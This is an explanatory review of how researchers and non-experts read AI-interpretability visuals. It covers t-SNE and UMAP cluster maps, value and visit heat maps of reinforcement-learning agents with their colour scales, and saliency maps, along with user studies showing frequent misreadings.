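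Most papers that involved one of the first three tasks used a suitable method. The share was much lower for the other four, because researchers used t-SNE and UMAP for these as well. Of the four main methods, t-SNE had the most misuses and UMAP had the highest rate of misuse. Around half of the uses of PCA and MDS also counted as at least partly unsuitable, so choosing an older method doesn't show that an author understands which tasks it suits.

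In 44% of the papers, the authors gave no specific reason for their choice of method. Others wrote that t-SNE or UMAP represents the data faithfully, which is true of near neighbours, but then used the map to judge distances. The pattern was similar in papers published after the best-known online guides to t-SNE (2016) and UMAP (2019), so the guides' clear warnings had not been enough to change it.

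These figures count mismatches between a method and a task, so they do not measure how often specialists reached false conclusions. An author who compares two clusters on a t-SNE map may still be right, or may later check the comparison on the original data. Jeon and colleagues also had to judge each method as a whole, because almost none of the papers reported settings such as perplexity. Even so, the review shows that specialists often rely on features of a map that the method does not preserve.

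### What the researchers said

Jeon and colleagues then interviewed 12 people who regularly use these maps in their work. Six were visual analytics researchers, and the others worked in fields such as computer vision, chemistry and bioinformatics. They had one to seven years of experience with dimensionality reduction, and most would count as experts in a study that divided readers by profession.

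Five of the 12 found it hard to choose a final map because the result changed so much with the settings, and three of these admitted they did not know how to set them. Four knew of no methods besides t-SNE, UMAP and PCA, and two of those four could hardly tell the three apart. Eight had adjusted the settings by hand to get a map that was easy to interpret or pleasing to look at, with well-separated groups, and four of them had done so without understanding what the settings did. Gleave and colleagues also chose their perplexity for a clear picture, but disclosed the alternatives they had tried.

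Ignorance only partly explained the participants' choice of method. Three used UMAP because they feared that reviewers would criticise a less familiar method. Five had followed colleagues' recommendations, and one said of an adviser's suggestion, "I used it without verification". Two had asked ChatGPT, which suggested t-SNE, UMAP and PCA. The popular method is a sensible choice for someone who wants to publish, even if it is wrong for the task, so better knowledge alone might not change which method people choose.

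The researchers also asked eight specialists in dimensionality reduction why the warnings had failed. Five blamed the available software, because t-SNE and UMAP have well-maintained programs while the alternatives are hard to find and run. Two pointed out that even the survey papers meant to help are hard for novices to understand.

Two of the specialists suspected that people are naturally drawn to well-separated clusters, which t-SNE and UMAP exaggerate. This fits what the practitioners said about adjusting their maps, but the undergraduates studied by Lewis and colleagues disliked clustered t-SNE maps. Those undergraduates saw only white dots on a black background, whereas published maps often colour the dots by class, so the appeal may come from clean patches of colour. Alternatively, researchers may acquire the preference at work, from papers in which tidy clusters count as a success.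 If so, experience would make readers more prone to one kind of error while protecting them from others.

### Comparing clusters in four sciences

Visual analytics researchers build tools for other people, so their habits may not be typical. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (Cashman, Keller and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 71 papers from biology, chemistry, physics and business to see how scientists interpret maps of their own data. Of these, 46 (65%) compared clusters with one another, and 34 (48%) gave meaning to the axes or to whole regions of the map. Only nine discussed a single point, and five discussed outliers.

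The most common use was therefore one that t-SNE and UMAP support poorly. But 65% is not an error rate, because the scientists used PCA much more often than either of those methods, and distances on a PCA plot have a clearer meaning. Cashman and colleagues still conclude that misinterpretation is common, particularly when people read the finished map by eye. They seldom saw scientists compare cluster densities, so in these fields, mistaking a large cluster for a varied one may be rarer than trusting the gaps between clusters too much.

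They also describe how scientists often colour the dots by a known category, such as healthy and diseased tissue, and treat visible separation as proof that their measurements can distinguish the two. Some researchers, especially in biology, then trust the same map enough to look for new patterns in it. Someone studying a game-playing agent could easily do the same, by checking that the familiar phases of the game appear as separate clusters and then believing whatever else the map seems to show. The first check helps, but it only tests the groups the researcher already knew about.

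One chemistry paper in the sample shows how much the choice of method can affect such a result. The researchers wanted to distinguish species of turmeric and related plants by their chemical profiles. PCA did not clearly separate three of the species, and the researchers left that plot out. They then used a method that takes the species labels as input, which did separate them. The second result may be sound, but this method uses the labels to find directions that separate the species, so separation on its plot is weaker evidence than it would have been with PCA.

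Other researchers in the sample were more careful. One group, studying how a drug affects the fly brain, used PCA to find which molecules might have changed and noted that the plots were hard to interpret precisely. They then measured the level of each molecule and tested the differences statistically. They used the map to form hypotheses and other evidence to test them, much as Zahavy and colleagues did with Pacman's bonus bricks.

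### When the map shows the wrong clusters

Even a careful reader can reach a wrong conclusion when the map itself is misleading. *Perception and Misperception of Clustering in Nonlinear Dimension Reduction*, a user study in Lakshika's doctoral thesis, examined this with 127 people recruited through Prolific, an online platform for research participants.

Each participant saw two displays side by side and decided whether they showed the same data. One display was a map made with t-SNE, UMAP or one of three newer methods (PHATE, PaCMAP and TriMAP). The other was a *tour*, an animation that moves smoothly through many flat views of the data, like the shadow of an object as it turns. Individual views can hide structure, but unlike t-SNE, a tour does not bend or tear the data. The data had four dimensions and three clusters of different shapes, two of them close together and the third farther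 away. The two displays showed the same data in 15 of the 20 trials and different data in four. The remaining trial checked that the participant was paying attention.

The analysis covered the 1,905 trials with matching data. It estimated how the chance of a correct answer changed as the clusters moved apart:

log[ P / (1 − P) ] = μₘ + βₘd + γⱼ

P is the probability that person j answers "same", and d is how separated the clusters are, from 0 for the least separated dataset to 1 for the most. Each mapping method m has its own starting level μₘ and slope βₘ, and γⱼ adjusts for how readily person j answers "same" compared with other people.

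Participants recognised the data more often when the clusters were farther apart in UMAP (slope 1.15), but less often when they were farther apart in t-SNE (slope −2.61). A person with an even chance of answering "same" for the least separated clusters would have a 76% chance for the most separated ones with UMAP, and a 7% chance with t-SNE. The other three methods showed no statistically significant trend. A second measure of separation gave the same pattern.

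The t-SNE result is surprising, because clusters that are far apart ought to be the easiest to show. In one example, t-SNE placed well-separated clusters close together and split one of them in two, so the map appeared to contain four groups while the tour clearly showed three. Participants who answered "different" were wrong about the data but had described the two pictures accurately. If t-SNE did this to an agent's states, a reader might report one phase of play too many, however carefully they looked at the dots. Neither t-SNE nor UMAP is always better. For another dataset, with poorly separated clusters, two thirds of the answers were correct with t-SNE and none with UMAP, although only a handful of people judged each version.

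The study reports trends but no overall error rate. It also leaves out the trials with different data, which makes the UMAP result harder to interpret. A map with three tidy groups could match almost any animation that also has three, so people might have accepted the wrong data just as readily. Comparing trials with the same data and trials with different data would show whether people recognised the structure or had just become more willing to say "same".

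After the trials, participants reported whether they used PCA, or methods such as t-SNE and UMAP, in their work. The study does not compare the answers of those who did with the answers of those who did not, so it does not show whether experience helps. Experience could plausibly help or hurt, because someone who knows that t-SNE can split clusters might disregard an extra group and correctly answer "same", but might also dismiss a real difference.

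### Better tools and what they ask of readers

One response to specialists misusing these methods despite years of warnings is to take some of the decisions away from them. Jeon, Park and colleagues (2025) recommended this, with some reluctance, in an earlier version of *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*. They imagined a program called VoyagerDR that would choose the best method and settings for a given dataset and task. In the journal version, Jeon and colleagues instead recommended that software handle repetitive work, such as tuning, while people keep the final decision. They were concerned that people who never make these choices would never learn to question a bad map. They also suggested assistants that estimate how much a user knows and warn them when a setting looks wrong, but first someone would have to find a reliable way to measure that knowledge.

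The researchers did not test these proposals on experts or novices. The proposals would also help the person who makes a map more than the person who reads it. A program could correctly choose t-SNE to reveal the phases of an agent's play, but a manager who later saw the map in a report could still assume that the distance between two phases is meaningful.

Jeon and colleagues also give a procedure that analysts can already follow. The analyst names the task, picks a method and a quality score that suit it, uses that score to tune the settings, and then adds a display that marks badly placed points. This would have prevented many of the mismatches in their review. However, the analyst needs to know which methods exist and how they differ, and several of the interviewed researchers lacked at least some of that knowledge.

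Readers also have to learn to interpret extra displays like these. t-viSNE, an interactive tool that Chatzimparmpas, Martins and Kerren presented in 2020, surrounds a t-SNE map with views of how well it preserves distances and neighbourhoods, how dense each neighbourhood was in the original data, and how the settings affect the result. These views address the main pitfalls of t-SNE by restoring information that the map discards. Someone who already knows what can go wrong can use them to check for it instead of guessing. But a newcomer who could not interpret one picture now has several, and has to understand, for example, that a region can preserve neighbourhoods well and distances badly.

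Another remedy is to show many maps of the same data, so that readers can see which features remain when the method or settings change. Jeon and colleagues argue that comparing projections is the real purpose of this kind of analysis, and that no single map is the right one. Comparing several t-SNE maps can expose clusters that arose by chance, but a gap that appears on all of them may still be an artefact, because they all represent large distances poorly. Readers who do not know this could become more confident in a false conclusion than if they had seen only one map.

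A tour also shows many projections, and Lakshika's participants saw a tour in every trial. The study used it as the reference for judging the maps and did not test how well people understood the tour alone, so it is unclear whether novices would count clusters more accurately with a tour than with a t-SNE map. Lakshika chose four-dimensional data partly to avoid overloading viewers. An agent's embedding can have hundreds of dimensions, so it would probably need to be reduced by PCA before a tour, and readers would again have to ask what the reduction had removed.

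## Reading heat maps of values, visits and actions

On a cluster map, an algorithm decides where each dot goes, and many misreadings come from trusting those positions too much. A heat map drawn over a maze or a game board avoids this problem, because neighbouring cells in the picture are also neighbours in the environment. The difficulty lies in the colour instead. Researchers may colour the same maze by state value, by Q-value, by number of visits or by the probability of an action, and the four pictures can look much alike. (Saliency maps, which colour the agent's input, are a separate matter.)

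### Four quantities on one floor plan

The table assumes that a brighter cell has a higher number, although many maps use the opposite convention.

| Map | How researchers compute it | What a bright cell means | Common wrong reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| State value | Place the agent in each cell and record the return it expects | The agent expects to do well from here on | The choice made here is important |
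| Q-value | Record the expected return for one particular action in each cell | The agent expects to do well if it takes this action first | The agent takes this action here |
| Visits | Count the time steps spent in each cell over many episodes | The agent was often here | The agent prefers to be here |
| Action probability | Record how likely the policy is to choose one action in each cell | The agent usually takes this action here | This action is much better than the others |

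For an agent that always takes the action with the largest Q-value, the value of a state is that Q-value:

V(s) = max Q(s, a)

Other policies are stochastic, which means, as Saulières explains, that they give each action a probability π(a|s). The value of a state is then an average of the Q-values, weighted by those probabilities:

V(s) = Σ π(a|s) Q(s, a), summed over the actions

If two actions have Q-values of 2 and 8, and the policy picks the better one 90% of the time, the state's value is 7.4. A value map therefore depends on the agent's policy. A cell from which a good player would win easily can have a low value because this agent plays badly from there.

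A set of Q-value maps has one map per action. If a cell is bright on the "left" map but brighter on the "right" map, the agent goes right. PolicyExplainer, the interface by Mishra and colleagues, shows the choice directly by placing all of a state's actions side by side and drawing a coloured border around the one the policy takes.

Readers can easily infer too much about an agent's motives from a visit map, even though it looks like the easiest of the four to interpret. If every episode starts in the same cell, 100 episodes give that cell at least 100 visits, whatever the agent prefers. A doorway is bright for any agent that has to pass through it, and so is a corner where an agent gets stuck. Visits are evidence of preference only where the agent could have gone elsewhere about as easily, such as when two equally long routes lead to the exit. Dark cells are just as ambiguous. Zahavy and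 colleagues' Seaquest agent never entered the bottom third of the screen. A visit map would make that obvious, but not whether the agent had learned to avoid the area or had never discovered what was there.

Value maps have a related problem, because they usually contain no blank cells. A network produces a number for any input, including situations it never met in training. One method Mishra and colleagues used estimates a Q-value as a weighted sum of the state's features. If such an agent has learned values of 2, 4 and 6 for the first three columns of a maze, the sum can give 8 for the fourth, even if that column is a pit the agent has never entered. *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* notes that errors are more likely in states the agent rarely samples. Leaving rarely visited cells blank would help, provided the mapmaker counts visits made during training, because a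 trained agent may avoid a cell that it explored thoroughly and learned was bad.

The value map for Mishra and colleagues' Taxi agent does not have this weakness, because they tried every action the same number of times in every state, so each value is based on some experience.

### A bright cell and an important choice

An agent might have two possible actions in each of two states, with Q-values of 10.0 and 10.1 in state A and 2 and 8 in state B. The choice matters far more in B, where the worse action's Q-value is 6 lower, than in A, where it is only 0.1 lower. But if the agent takes the better action in both states, A has a value of 10.1 and B has a value of 8, so A is brighter on a value map. Someone using the map to find the agent's decisive moments might therefore start with A.

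PolicyExplainer has a separate measure for this, called criticality:

C(s) = max Q(s, a) − (1/N) Σ Q(s, a), where N is the number of actions

A state's criticality is how much the agent would lose on average if it made one random move there and then returned to its policy. It is 0.05 in state A and 3 in state B. The interface lists states in order of criticality and shows the value of each in a coloured box beside it, so the user can see that ordering them by value would give a different list.

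Criticality also doesn't show how Q-values are distributed across actions. With six actions, a state where five have a Q-value of 10 and one has −20 gets a criticality of 5. So does a state where one action has a Q-value of 10 and the other five have 4. In the first state, the agent only has to avoid one disastrous action, while in the second it has to find the best one. A reader needs the individual Q-values to tell these states apart.

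A map of action probabilities reveals the difference between A and B only for some policies. Some use the softmax function, which makes each action's probability proportional to e to the power of its Q-value. Such a policy would choose the better action 52% of the time in A and 99.8% of the time in B, so B would be brighter. A policy that always takes the better action would show 100% in both cells, so they would look the same.

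In Taxi, the agent loses one point per step and earns 20 for completing a trip. Without discounting, a state n steps from the end has a value of about 20 − n, while a wrong move usually lowers the score by only one or two points. A value map of Taxi therefore mostly shows how much of the trip remains, and very little about where a mistake would lose the most points.

### One colour scale or several

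To colour a cell, a plotting program usually converts its number x into a position c on the colour scale:

c = (x − min) / (max − min)

The lowest number on a heat map gets the colour at one end of the scale, and the highest gets the colour at the other. If the program sets the minimum and maximum separately for each map, maps with very different numbers can look the same. If the values on one map run from 0 to 0.02 and those on another from 0 to 2.0, both peaks get the same colour, although one is a hundred times the other. Someone comparing maps of an agent from early and late in training could conclude that its value estimates had not changed.

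On a shared scale from 0 to 2.0, the smaller peak gets c = 0.01 and is almost invisible. This shows the difference in size accurately but hides any pattern within the fainter map. A logarithmic scale from 0.001 to 10 is a compromise that puts the two peaks at about c = 0.33 and c = 0.83, so both are visible and clearly different. But zero and negative numbers have no logarithm, which is awkward for visit maps with empty cells and for value maps of agents that expect penalties.

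A colour scale fitted to each picture can also hide whether values are positive or negative, since a map running from −5 to −1 gets the same colours as one running from 1 to 5. Towers and colleagues found that the sign of the predicted rewards alone was enough for people to recognise the Ms. Pac-Man agent that was trying to lose a life.

PolicyExplainer's StackBot example shows how a shared colour scale can hide a small difference between actions. A robot that can carry two boxes picks up only one at a time, and the Q-value for picking up the second box is slightly lower than for moving on. The rewards for the whole task add up to 1,240 before step costs and discounting. On a scale that wide, a difference of 5 points would cover 0.4% of the colour range, too little to see. PolicyExplainer shows the exact value when the user hovers over an action.

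People are much better at comparing colours than at reading numbers from them. *Color Coding of Large Value Ranges Applied to Meteorological Data* (2022) tested 53 people, about half of them with degrees in meteorology, on maps of the ice in clouds. The measurements ran from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻², and the colour scales were logarithmic. When participants compared two marked regions, 98% were right with a rainbow scale and 98% with viridis, which runs from dark purple through green to yellow. When they had to name the largest and smallest power of ten on the map, 69% were right with the rainbow scale but only 10% with viridis. Each figure comes from a single picture, and the pictures showed different days, so the exact gap is uncertain. Meteorologists did no better than the others. The researchers also rejected colour scales fitted to each dataset, because readers could not then compare one day's map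 with the next.

The rainbow scale can mislead readers, even though it helps them read numbers. *Model dispersion with PRISM* (2019) points out that jet, a common rainbow scale, is brightest in the middle of its range. A reader who looks for the brightest cells on a value map drawn with jet will find those with mid-range values. Specialists disagree about how serious such flaws are. According to *A Review and Collation of Graphical Perception Knowledge for Visualization Recommendation* (2021), Liu and Heer want to abandon the rainbow scale, whereas Reda and colleagues recommend it for reading values from finely detailed maps.

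### When readers expect dark to mean more

Many people assume that darker colours stand for larger numbers. The largest test of this assumption, reported by Zimnicki, Tseng and colleagues (2023) in *Effects of data distribution and granularity on color semantics*, used abstract data unrelated to AI. Each of the 1,723 online participants saw ten maps without a legend and was asked which side had the larger numbers. With plain blue or red scales, people consistently chose the darker side, on both white and black backgrounds.

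The results for viridis and a similar scale, plasma, were less consistent. When a smooth map had a large dark area, people read darker colours as larger values on a white background but lighter colours as larger values on a black one. In several other conditions, their answers were close to chance. The researchers had not predicted this pattern and could not explain it.

Viridis, the default colour map in the widely used plotting library Matplotlib, shows the highest numbers in yellow, its lightest colour. If an agent keeps to a few routes, its visit map is mostly dark with a light path through it. On a white page without a legend, some readers could think the agent visits the dark area most. Knowing where the agent starts would probably correct this mistake, but a newcomer has fewer such clues when reading a value map.

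Readers cannot reliably tell from the shape of a bright patch whether it marks high values. *The relation between color and spatial structure for interpreting colormap data visualizations* (Sibrel, Rathore and colleagues, 2020) reports four experiments on whether people expect a compact "hotspot" to mark the largest numbers, as on a weather map. The expectation affected people's speed only when hotspots were a reliable cue and stood out strongly. Even then, people were faster when the hotspot was dark.

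A legend helps but does not remove the assumption. In *Divided Attention Amplifies the Importance of Expectation-Aligned Visualization Design*, Kim, Chinni and colleagues (2026) showed people maps of imaginary animal sightings. The legend assigned "greater" to the dark end of the colour scale in half the trials and to the light end in the other half. Some participants only had to say which side had more sightings. Others also had to watch a stream of phone messages and "like" those that mentioned pets.

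In the first experiment, 167 people read maps with no time limit. They typically took two seconds to answer, and were about 0.17 seconds faster when dark meant more. Among those who only read the maps, the number of errors did not differ significantly between the two kinds of legend. Among those who also watched phone messages, the odds of an error were about 1.7 times as high when light meant more. In the second experiment, 117 people had 1.75 seconds per map. The odds of an error were about 2.4 times as high when light meant more, and the phone task did not significantly change that ratio.

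The first experiment may understate the problem because the researchers excluded the 28 people with fewer than 50 correct answers in 80 trials. This rule would have excluded anyone who ignored the legend and always chose the darker side, since they would have been right in only 40 trials. The second experiment had no such rule, which may partly explain why its errors differed more. A clear legend is probably enough for someone studying an agent's value map at leisure. An operator who watches a live map while doing other work would be safer if darker colours meant larger values.

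### Asking PolicyExplainer why

Mishra and colleagues designed PolicyExplainer for people who don't know reinforcement learning. They first consulted, by email and survey, three researchers in the field who had each worked on explaining AI to non-experts for at least four years. These researchers wanted users to be able to explore the states and the actions taken in them, and to inspect single states in a meaningful form. From this advice and published work, Mishra and colleagues concluded that users also needed to question the agent and to choose which explanations to see, so that the full list would not overwhelm them.

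The interface uses a decision tree to answer three kinds of question. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no tests on a state's features, ending in an action. The researchers trained the tree on the recorded states and the action the policy takes in each, and it matched the policy at least 99% of the time.

- **Why this action?** The answer lists the tests that lead to the action in this state.
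- **Why not another action?** The program finds the most similar state in which the policy takes the other action, and shows the rules for both.
- **When does the agent take this action?** The answer gives the three rules for that action that cover the most states.

For StackBot, the "why not" and "when" answers show that the robot picks up a box only when it is carrying nothing, which explains its odd behaviour much better than a small dip in a Q-value does. However, the "when" answer leaves out rare cases, which may be the ones an auditor cares about. The "why not" answer depends on how the program measures similarity. It uses ordinary distance between lists of features, so unless someone rescales the features, a blood count in the thousands will outweigh a measurement that ranges from 0 to 1.

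The "why" answer describes a pattern in the agent's choices, which may not match how the agent arrived at them. One participant noticed that the Taxi rules used the destination only once the passenger was aboard, and concluded that the agent "doesn't look at the destination feature". The rules show only that the tree can predict the action without using the destination. One could test the participant's claim by changing only the destination and checking whether the agent's Q-values or action changed.

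### Gains in trust and gains in accuracy

Ten computer science graduate students with little or no experience of reinforcement learning compared PolicyExplainer with a program that answered the same questions in text. After hands-on training with each interface, they studied nine explanations of the Taxi agent per interface, three for each type of question, and told the experimenter when they thought they had understood.

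| Measure | PolicyExplainer | Text explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Average time, "why" | 39.7 seconds | 97.8 seconds |
| Average time, "why not" | 58.5 seconds | 86.9 seconds |
| Average time, "when" | 56.2 seconds | 55.8 seconds |
| Abandoned trials | None reported | Several, left out of the times |
| Correct interpretations in completed trials | All | All |

The students rated PolicyExplainer much higher for understanding, trust and mental effort. The Mann–Whitney U statistic was 0 for understanding and effort and 2 for trust. Ten ratings per interface give 100 possible pairs between the two interfaces, and a U of 2 means that PolicyExplainer had the higher trust rating in all but, at most, a few of those pairs.

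The study found a large gain in trust but no gain in accuracy among completed trials, because both interfaces had perfect scores. PolicyExplainer did help people finish, since some gave up on the long text explanations. The accuracy check was also easy, because participants described an explanation in front of them and did not have to predict what the agent would do in a new state. The results therefore cannot show whether the extra trust was justified.

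Afterwards, the students explored the interface freely for ten minutes. Four found the Q-values intuitive, and one correctly explained why two of the taxi's moves scored slightly below the best one. The explanation is encouraging for the coloured Q-value display, but it came from one computer scientist and concerned a very simple task.

Mishra and colleagues report that the three HIV and vaccine researchers also interpreted the explanations correctly, but they give no scores, and a visualisation expert operated the interface for the researchers. One of the researchers suggested replacing Q-values with confidence values, which are easily confused with them. If a patient is likely to do well on any treatment, every drug can have a high Q-value even though there is little reason to choose one over another.

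### Predicting an agent from a value map

*Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* tests more directly whether a value map helps people predict an agent. Its 81 online participants watched an agent cross a grid to a green square and tried to learn which coloured shapes it avoided. The researchers rigged the first round so that everyone guessed wrong, then counted how many predicted the agent's direction correctly in both of the next two rounds.

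| What participants saw | Both predictions correct |
|---|---|
| Only the right answer after each round | 55.0% |
| Heat map of state values | 63.2% |
| Average Q-values of the two routes, in words | 66.7% |
| Text naming the danger or goal that mattered | 85.7% |

*Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* had about 20 people in each group, so the heat map group's 63.2% means 12 out of 19, compared with 11 out of 20 in the group without an explanation. The difference is far too small to show that the map helped. Only the text about dangers and goals did significantly better than no explanation. Six of the 19 people with the heat map called it useful, seven said it was not, and only about a fifth mentioned rewards when they explained their predictions. Most seem to have relied on what they had seen the agent do before.

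The map may have failed because it combined everything the agent cared about in one number. A low value could mean that a cell was near a dangerous shape or simply far from the goal. The researchers could also draw separate maps for rewards and penalties, using extra networks trained on one source of reward at a time:

U(s, a) = |r| + γ · max U(s′, a′)

Because the formula uses the absolute value of the reward r, a high number on the penalty map marks a cell close to danger. Separate maps might have shown participants which shapes to avoid, but a reader who expected high numbers to be good would have misread the penalty map. The heat-map group saw only the combined map, so the experiment does not show whether separate maps would help.

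A search of arXiv for work from 2025 and 2026 found no further reader studies of value maps and none of visit maps, although others may exist elsewhere. Recent experiments have mostly tested other formats. In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), people looked for an agent's faults by requesting video clips of particular situations, and six of the eight who used this tool revised their first explanation after watching the clips. *Abstracted Trajectory Visualization for Explainability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a pilot study of a format closer to visit maps, in which non-experts judged an agent's policy from drawings of its paths. But these drawings preserve the order of the agent's moves, which visit maps do not, so success with them would not show that people can infer a policy from visit counts.

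## How saliency maps are computed and what they can support

Researchers compute most saliency maps by repeatedly altering part of the agent's input and measuring how much one of the network's outputs changes. A bright patch can therefore mean different things, depending on what they altered and which output they measured.

### Gradients, masks and attention

The gradient method considers only tiny alterations. Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, describe it for an agent with Q-values. Near the current screen s₀, they approximate the Q-value of the chosen action with a linear formula:

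Q(s, a) ≈ wᵀs + b, where w = ∂Q(s, a)/∂s at s₀

Each pixel's entry in w is the rate at which the Q-value changes as that pixel gets slightly brighter. The table of these rates for all of a network's outputs is the Jacobian, so these pictures are also called Jacobian saliency maps. They are quick to compute, but a slight change to single pixels may not correspond to anything that can happen in the game. *Reconstructing Actions To Explain Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives an example from one game screen, where three gradient methods linked some pieces of food to moves that could not reach them. Two methods that remove information from the screen linked the food to the moves that led towards it.

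Iyer and colleagues prefer to remove whole objects. Their program finds each object by comparing the screen with stored images, paints over it in the background colour, and subtracts the new Q-value from the old one:

w = Q(s, a) − Q(sₒ, a), where sₒ is the screen without object o

If painting over a ghost raises the Q-value of "right" from 5 to 7, the ghost scores −2. The researchers call objects with negative scores "bad" and those with positive scores "good". The sign is useful, and many other saliency maps lack it. But the program can only score objects it has stored images of, so the map cannot show that the agent relies on something nobody thought to include.

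Some networks contain attention layers, which give each part of the input a weight and pass on a weighted mixture. Researchers can draw these weights directly as an attention map, without altering the input. The weights show where a layer takes its information from, but later layers may make little use of it. An attention map therefore does not establish that a region was necessary for the action, an objection that *Embodied Interpretability* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) raises to attention maps of robot policies.

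### Blurring a patch of the screen

Greydanus and colleagues blur one small area of the screen at a time. For a pixel at position (i, j), the altered frame is

I′ = I ⊙ (1 − M) + A ⊙ M

I is the original frame, A is a blurred copy of it, and ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The mask M is strongest at (i, j) and fades along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 pixels. Where M is 0.8, for example, the altered pixel is 20% original and 80% blurred. The result looks like the original frame with a soft smudge. If the smudge covers the ball in Pong, the network has less precise information about where the ball is.

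The saliency score for that position is half the squared change in the network's raw outputs:

S = ½ ‖u(I) − u(I′)‖²

Here u is the list of raw outputs, or logits, one per action, which softmax turns into action probabilities. A second map uses the value estimate V instead, with the score ½(V(I) − V(I′))².

Suppose an agent has two actions and raw outputs of 2 and 1. If blurring a patch changes them to 3 and 2, the patch's saliency score is ½(1² + 1²) = 1. But softmax depends only on the difference between the outputs, which is still 1, so the agent has a 73% chance of choosing the first action before and after the blur. The patch is bright on the map even though it had no effect on what the agent did.

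A second patch might move the outputs to 1.5 and 1.6. Its score is only ½(0.5² + 0.6²), or about 0.31, yet the probability of the first action falls from 73% to 48% and the other action becomes more likely. Someone comparing the two patches on the map would think the first was about three times as important. Greydanus and colleagues used raw outputs because they gave sharper maps than the probabilities did, but a sharper map is not necessarily more accurate. The same caution applies to Gleave and colleagues' choice of perplexity.

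The map is also coarser than it looks. The researchers calculated a score only at every fifth pixel of an 80 by 80 frame, which takes 256 blurs, and then enlarged the result to fit the full screen. The enlargement creates the smooth outlines between the scored pixels.

### Scoring the effect on one action

Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019) set out in *Explain Your Move* to stop saliency maps from highlighting things that have nothing to do with the chosen action. Their main example is a chess position in which the program Stockfish moves a bishop to trap the opponent's rook and queen. White's own queen plays no part in the trap, but earlier methods mark it as important because removing it changes the value of every move. They also mark a black pawn whose removal would make a different bishop move more attractive.

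Their method, SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), removes one piece at a time and combines two measurements. The first is how much the removal lowers the relative standing of the chosen action â:

P(s, â) = exp Q(s, â) / Σ exp Q(s, a), summed over all actions

Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â), where s′ is the altered state

The second measurement covers the other actions. SARFA leaves out â, converts the remaining Q-values to probabilities in the same way, and calculates the Kullback–Leibler divergence D between the probabilities after and before the removal. A large D means that the removal reshuffled the alternatives. SARFA turns this into a number between 0 and 1, K = 1 / (1 + D), and the final score is the harmonic mean of K and Δp:

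S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

If the raw outputs in the earlier example are treated as Q-values, Δp is 0 and so is the SARFA score. The table compares three methods on a state with three actions, whose Q-values are 2, 1 and 1. The agent chooses the first action.

| Q-values after removal | Half the squared change | Drop in the chosen action's Q-value | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 2 (every action improves equally) | 1.5 | −1 | 0 |
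| 1, 1, 1 (the chosen action gets worse) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.39 |
| 2, 2.5, 1 (another action overtakes it) | 1.13 | 0 | 0.38 |

The first row corresponds to White's queen, and SARFA handles it well. The third row resembles the black pawn. K is supposed to suppress the scores of such pieces, but it hardly does so here, because the action that overtakes the chosen one also lowers the chosen action's relative standing. SARFA scores also depend on the units of reward. If all the Q-values were ten times larger, the scores in the last two rows would be 0.80 and 0.74.

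To evaluate SARFA, Puri and colleagues asked three strong players to mark the important pieces in 100 chess puzzles, each with one correct move. SARFA's scores matched the majority's choices with an AUC of 0.92, which is the chance that a randomly chosen important piece scores higher than a randomly chosen unimportant one. Removing a piece that the players considered unimportant left the AUC at 0.92. These results show that SARFA picks out what strong players find important in a position. They don't show that Stockfish chose its moves for the same reasons, which matters because auditors most need to find agents whose reasons are strange.

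The researchers name three limits of their method. Removing pieces cannot show that an empty square mattered. An alteration can produce a state that is impossible in the game, such as Pong without a paddle. SARFA also tests each feature separately. If two pieces both guard a bishop, removing either one may change nothing, so both could score close to zero even though the move depends on having at least one of them.

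### What to find out before reading a map

A reader first needs to know which output the map explains. In Greydanus and colleagues' Breakout example, the far left of the brick wall lit up on the map for the value estimate within 20 frames of the agent starting to dig a tunnel, and stayed bright for the next 70. The trained agent's action map mainly highlighted the ball and paddle. In this kind of agent, the value estimate guides learning but does not choose actions during play. The bright bricks are therefore evidence that the network predicts reward from the tunnel, but much weaker evidence that the agent chooses actions in order to dig it.

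Even experts can misidentify which output a saliency score is computed from. Puri and colleagues describe Greydanus and colleagues' score as a difference between action probabilities, but the original formula uses raw outputs. In the two-action example, one version gives a score of 0 and the other a score of 1.

A saliency map also depends on how the image is altered. Blurring a plain black area leaves it black, so empty space always scores zero. Covering the area with a grey square removes more information, but it also adds edges that the network may respond to. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), which is about text models and not agents, counts an attribution as faithful only if it predicts the effect of the kinds of alteration that appeared in the model's training. Atari agents do not normally train on blurred screens, so saliency maps made by blurring would fail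 that condition.

Greydanus and colleagues blur only the newest frame, although their agents also remember earlier ones. This affects their best-known finding about Pong. While the ball approached, the map showed almost nothing except the agent's own paddle, "not even the ball". The researchers concluded that the agent had overfitted to its opponent and was exploiting the game's predictability with a memorised series of moves. They may be right, but an agent that remembers the ball's position and speed from earlier frames could also cope with a blur in the newest one. Starting the ball at unfamiliar angles would help distinguish the two explanations.

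Finally, the reader needs to know how the scores and colours are scaled. Squaring removes the sign, so a blur map cannot show whether an object attracted or deterred the agent. Squaring also exaggerates differences, since doubling the change quadruples the score. As with value maps, a colour scale fitted to each frame can make a patch look bright even when nothing in the frame had much effect.

Timing can also mislead. When Greydanus and colleagues reduced the agent's memory signal by 1%, the outputs in Pong and Breakout changed most just before the ball reached the paddle. They pointed out that the policy might be sensitive to any disturbance at that moment, so the change does not necessarily mean that the agent was relying on memory.

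### What researchers have concluded from the maps

Specialists know most of this, but their published conclusions often go well beyond what saliency maps can support. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019), Atrey, Clary and Jensen searched 90 papers that cited one of four kinds of saliency map and found 46 claims about agents in 11 of them.

| Kind of map | Claims | Infer features of the policy | Have further experimental support |
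|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Jacobian | 21 | 19 | 0 |
| Object | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Perturbation | 11 | 9 | 1 |
| All | 46 | 40 (87%) | 3 (7%) |

All 46 claims were based on the assumption that salience shows what the agent was focusing on. Most were also inferences from the bright areas and the agent's behaviour about what the agent had learned. In the racing game Enduro, for example, one network's saliency moved from the other cars to a counter when only 13 cars were left to overtake. The researchers wrote that "the agent celebrates in advance". The map supports the claim that the counter affected the output at that point, but not that the agent was celebrating.

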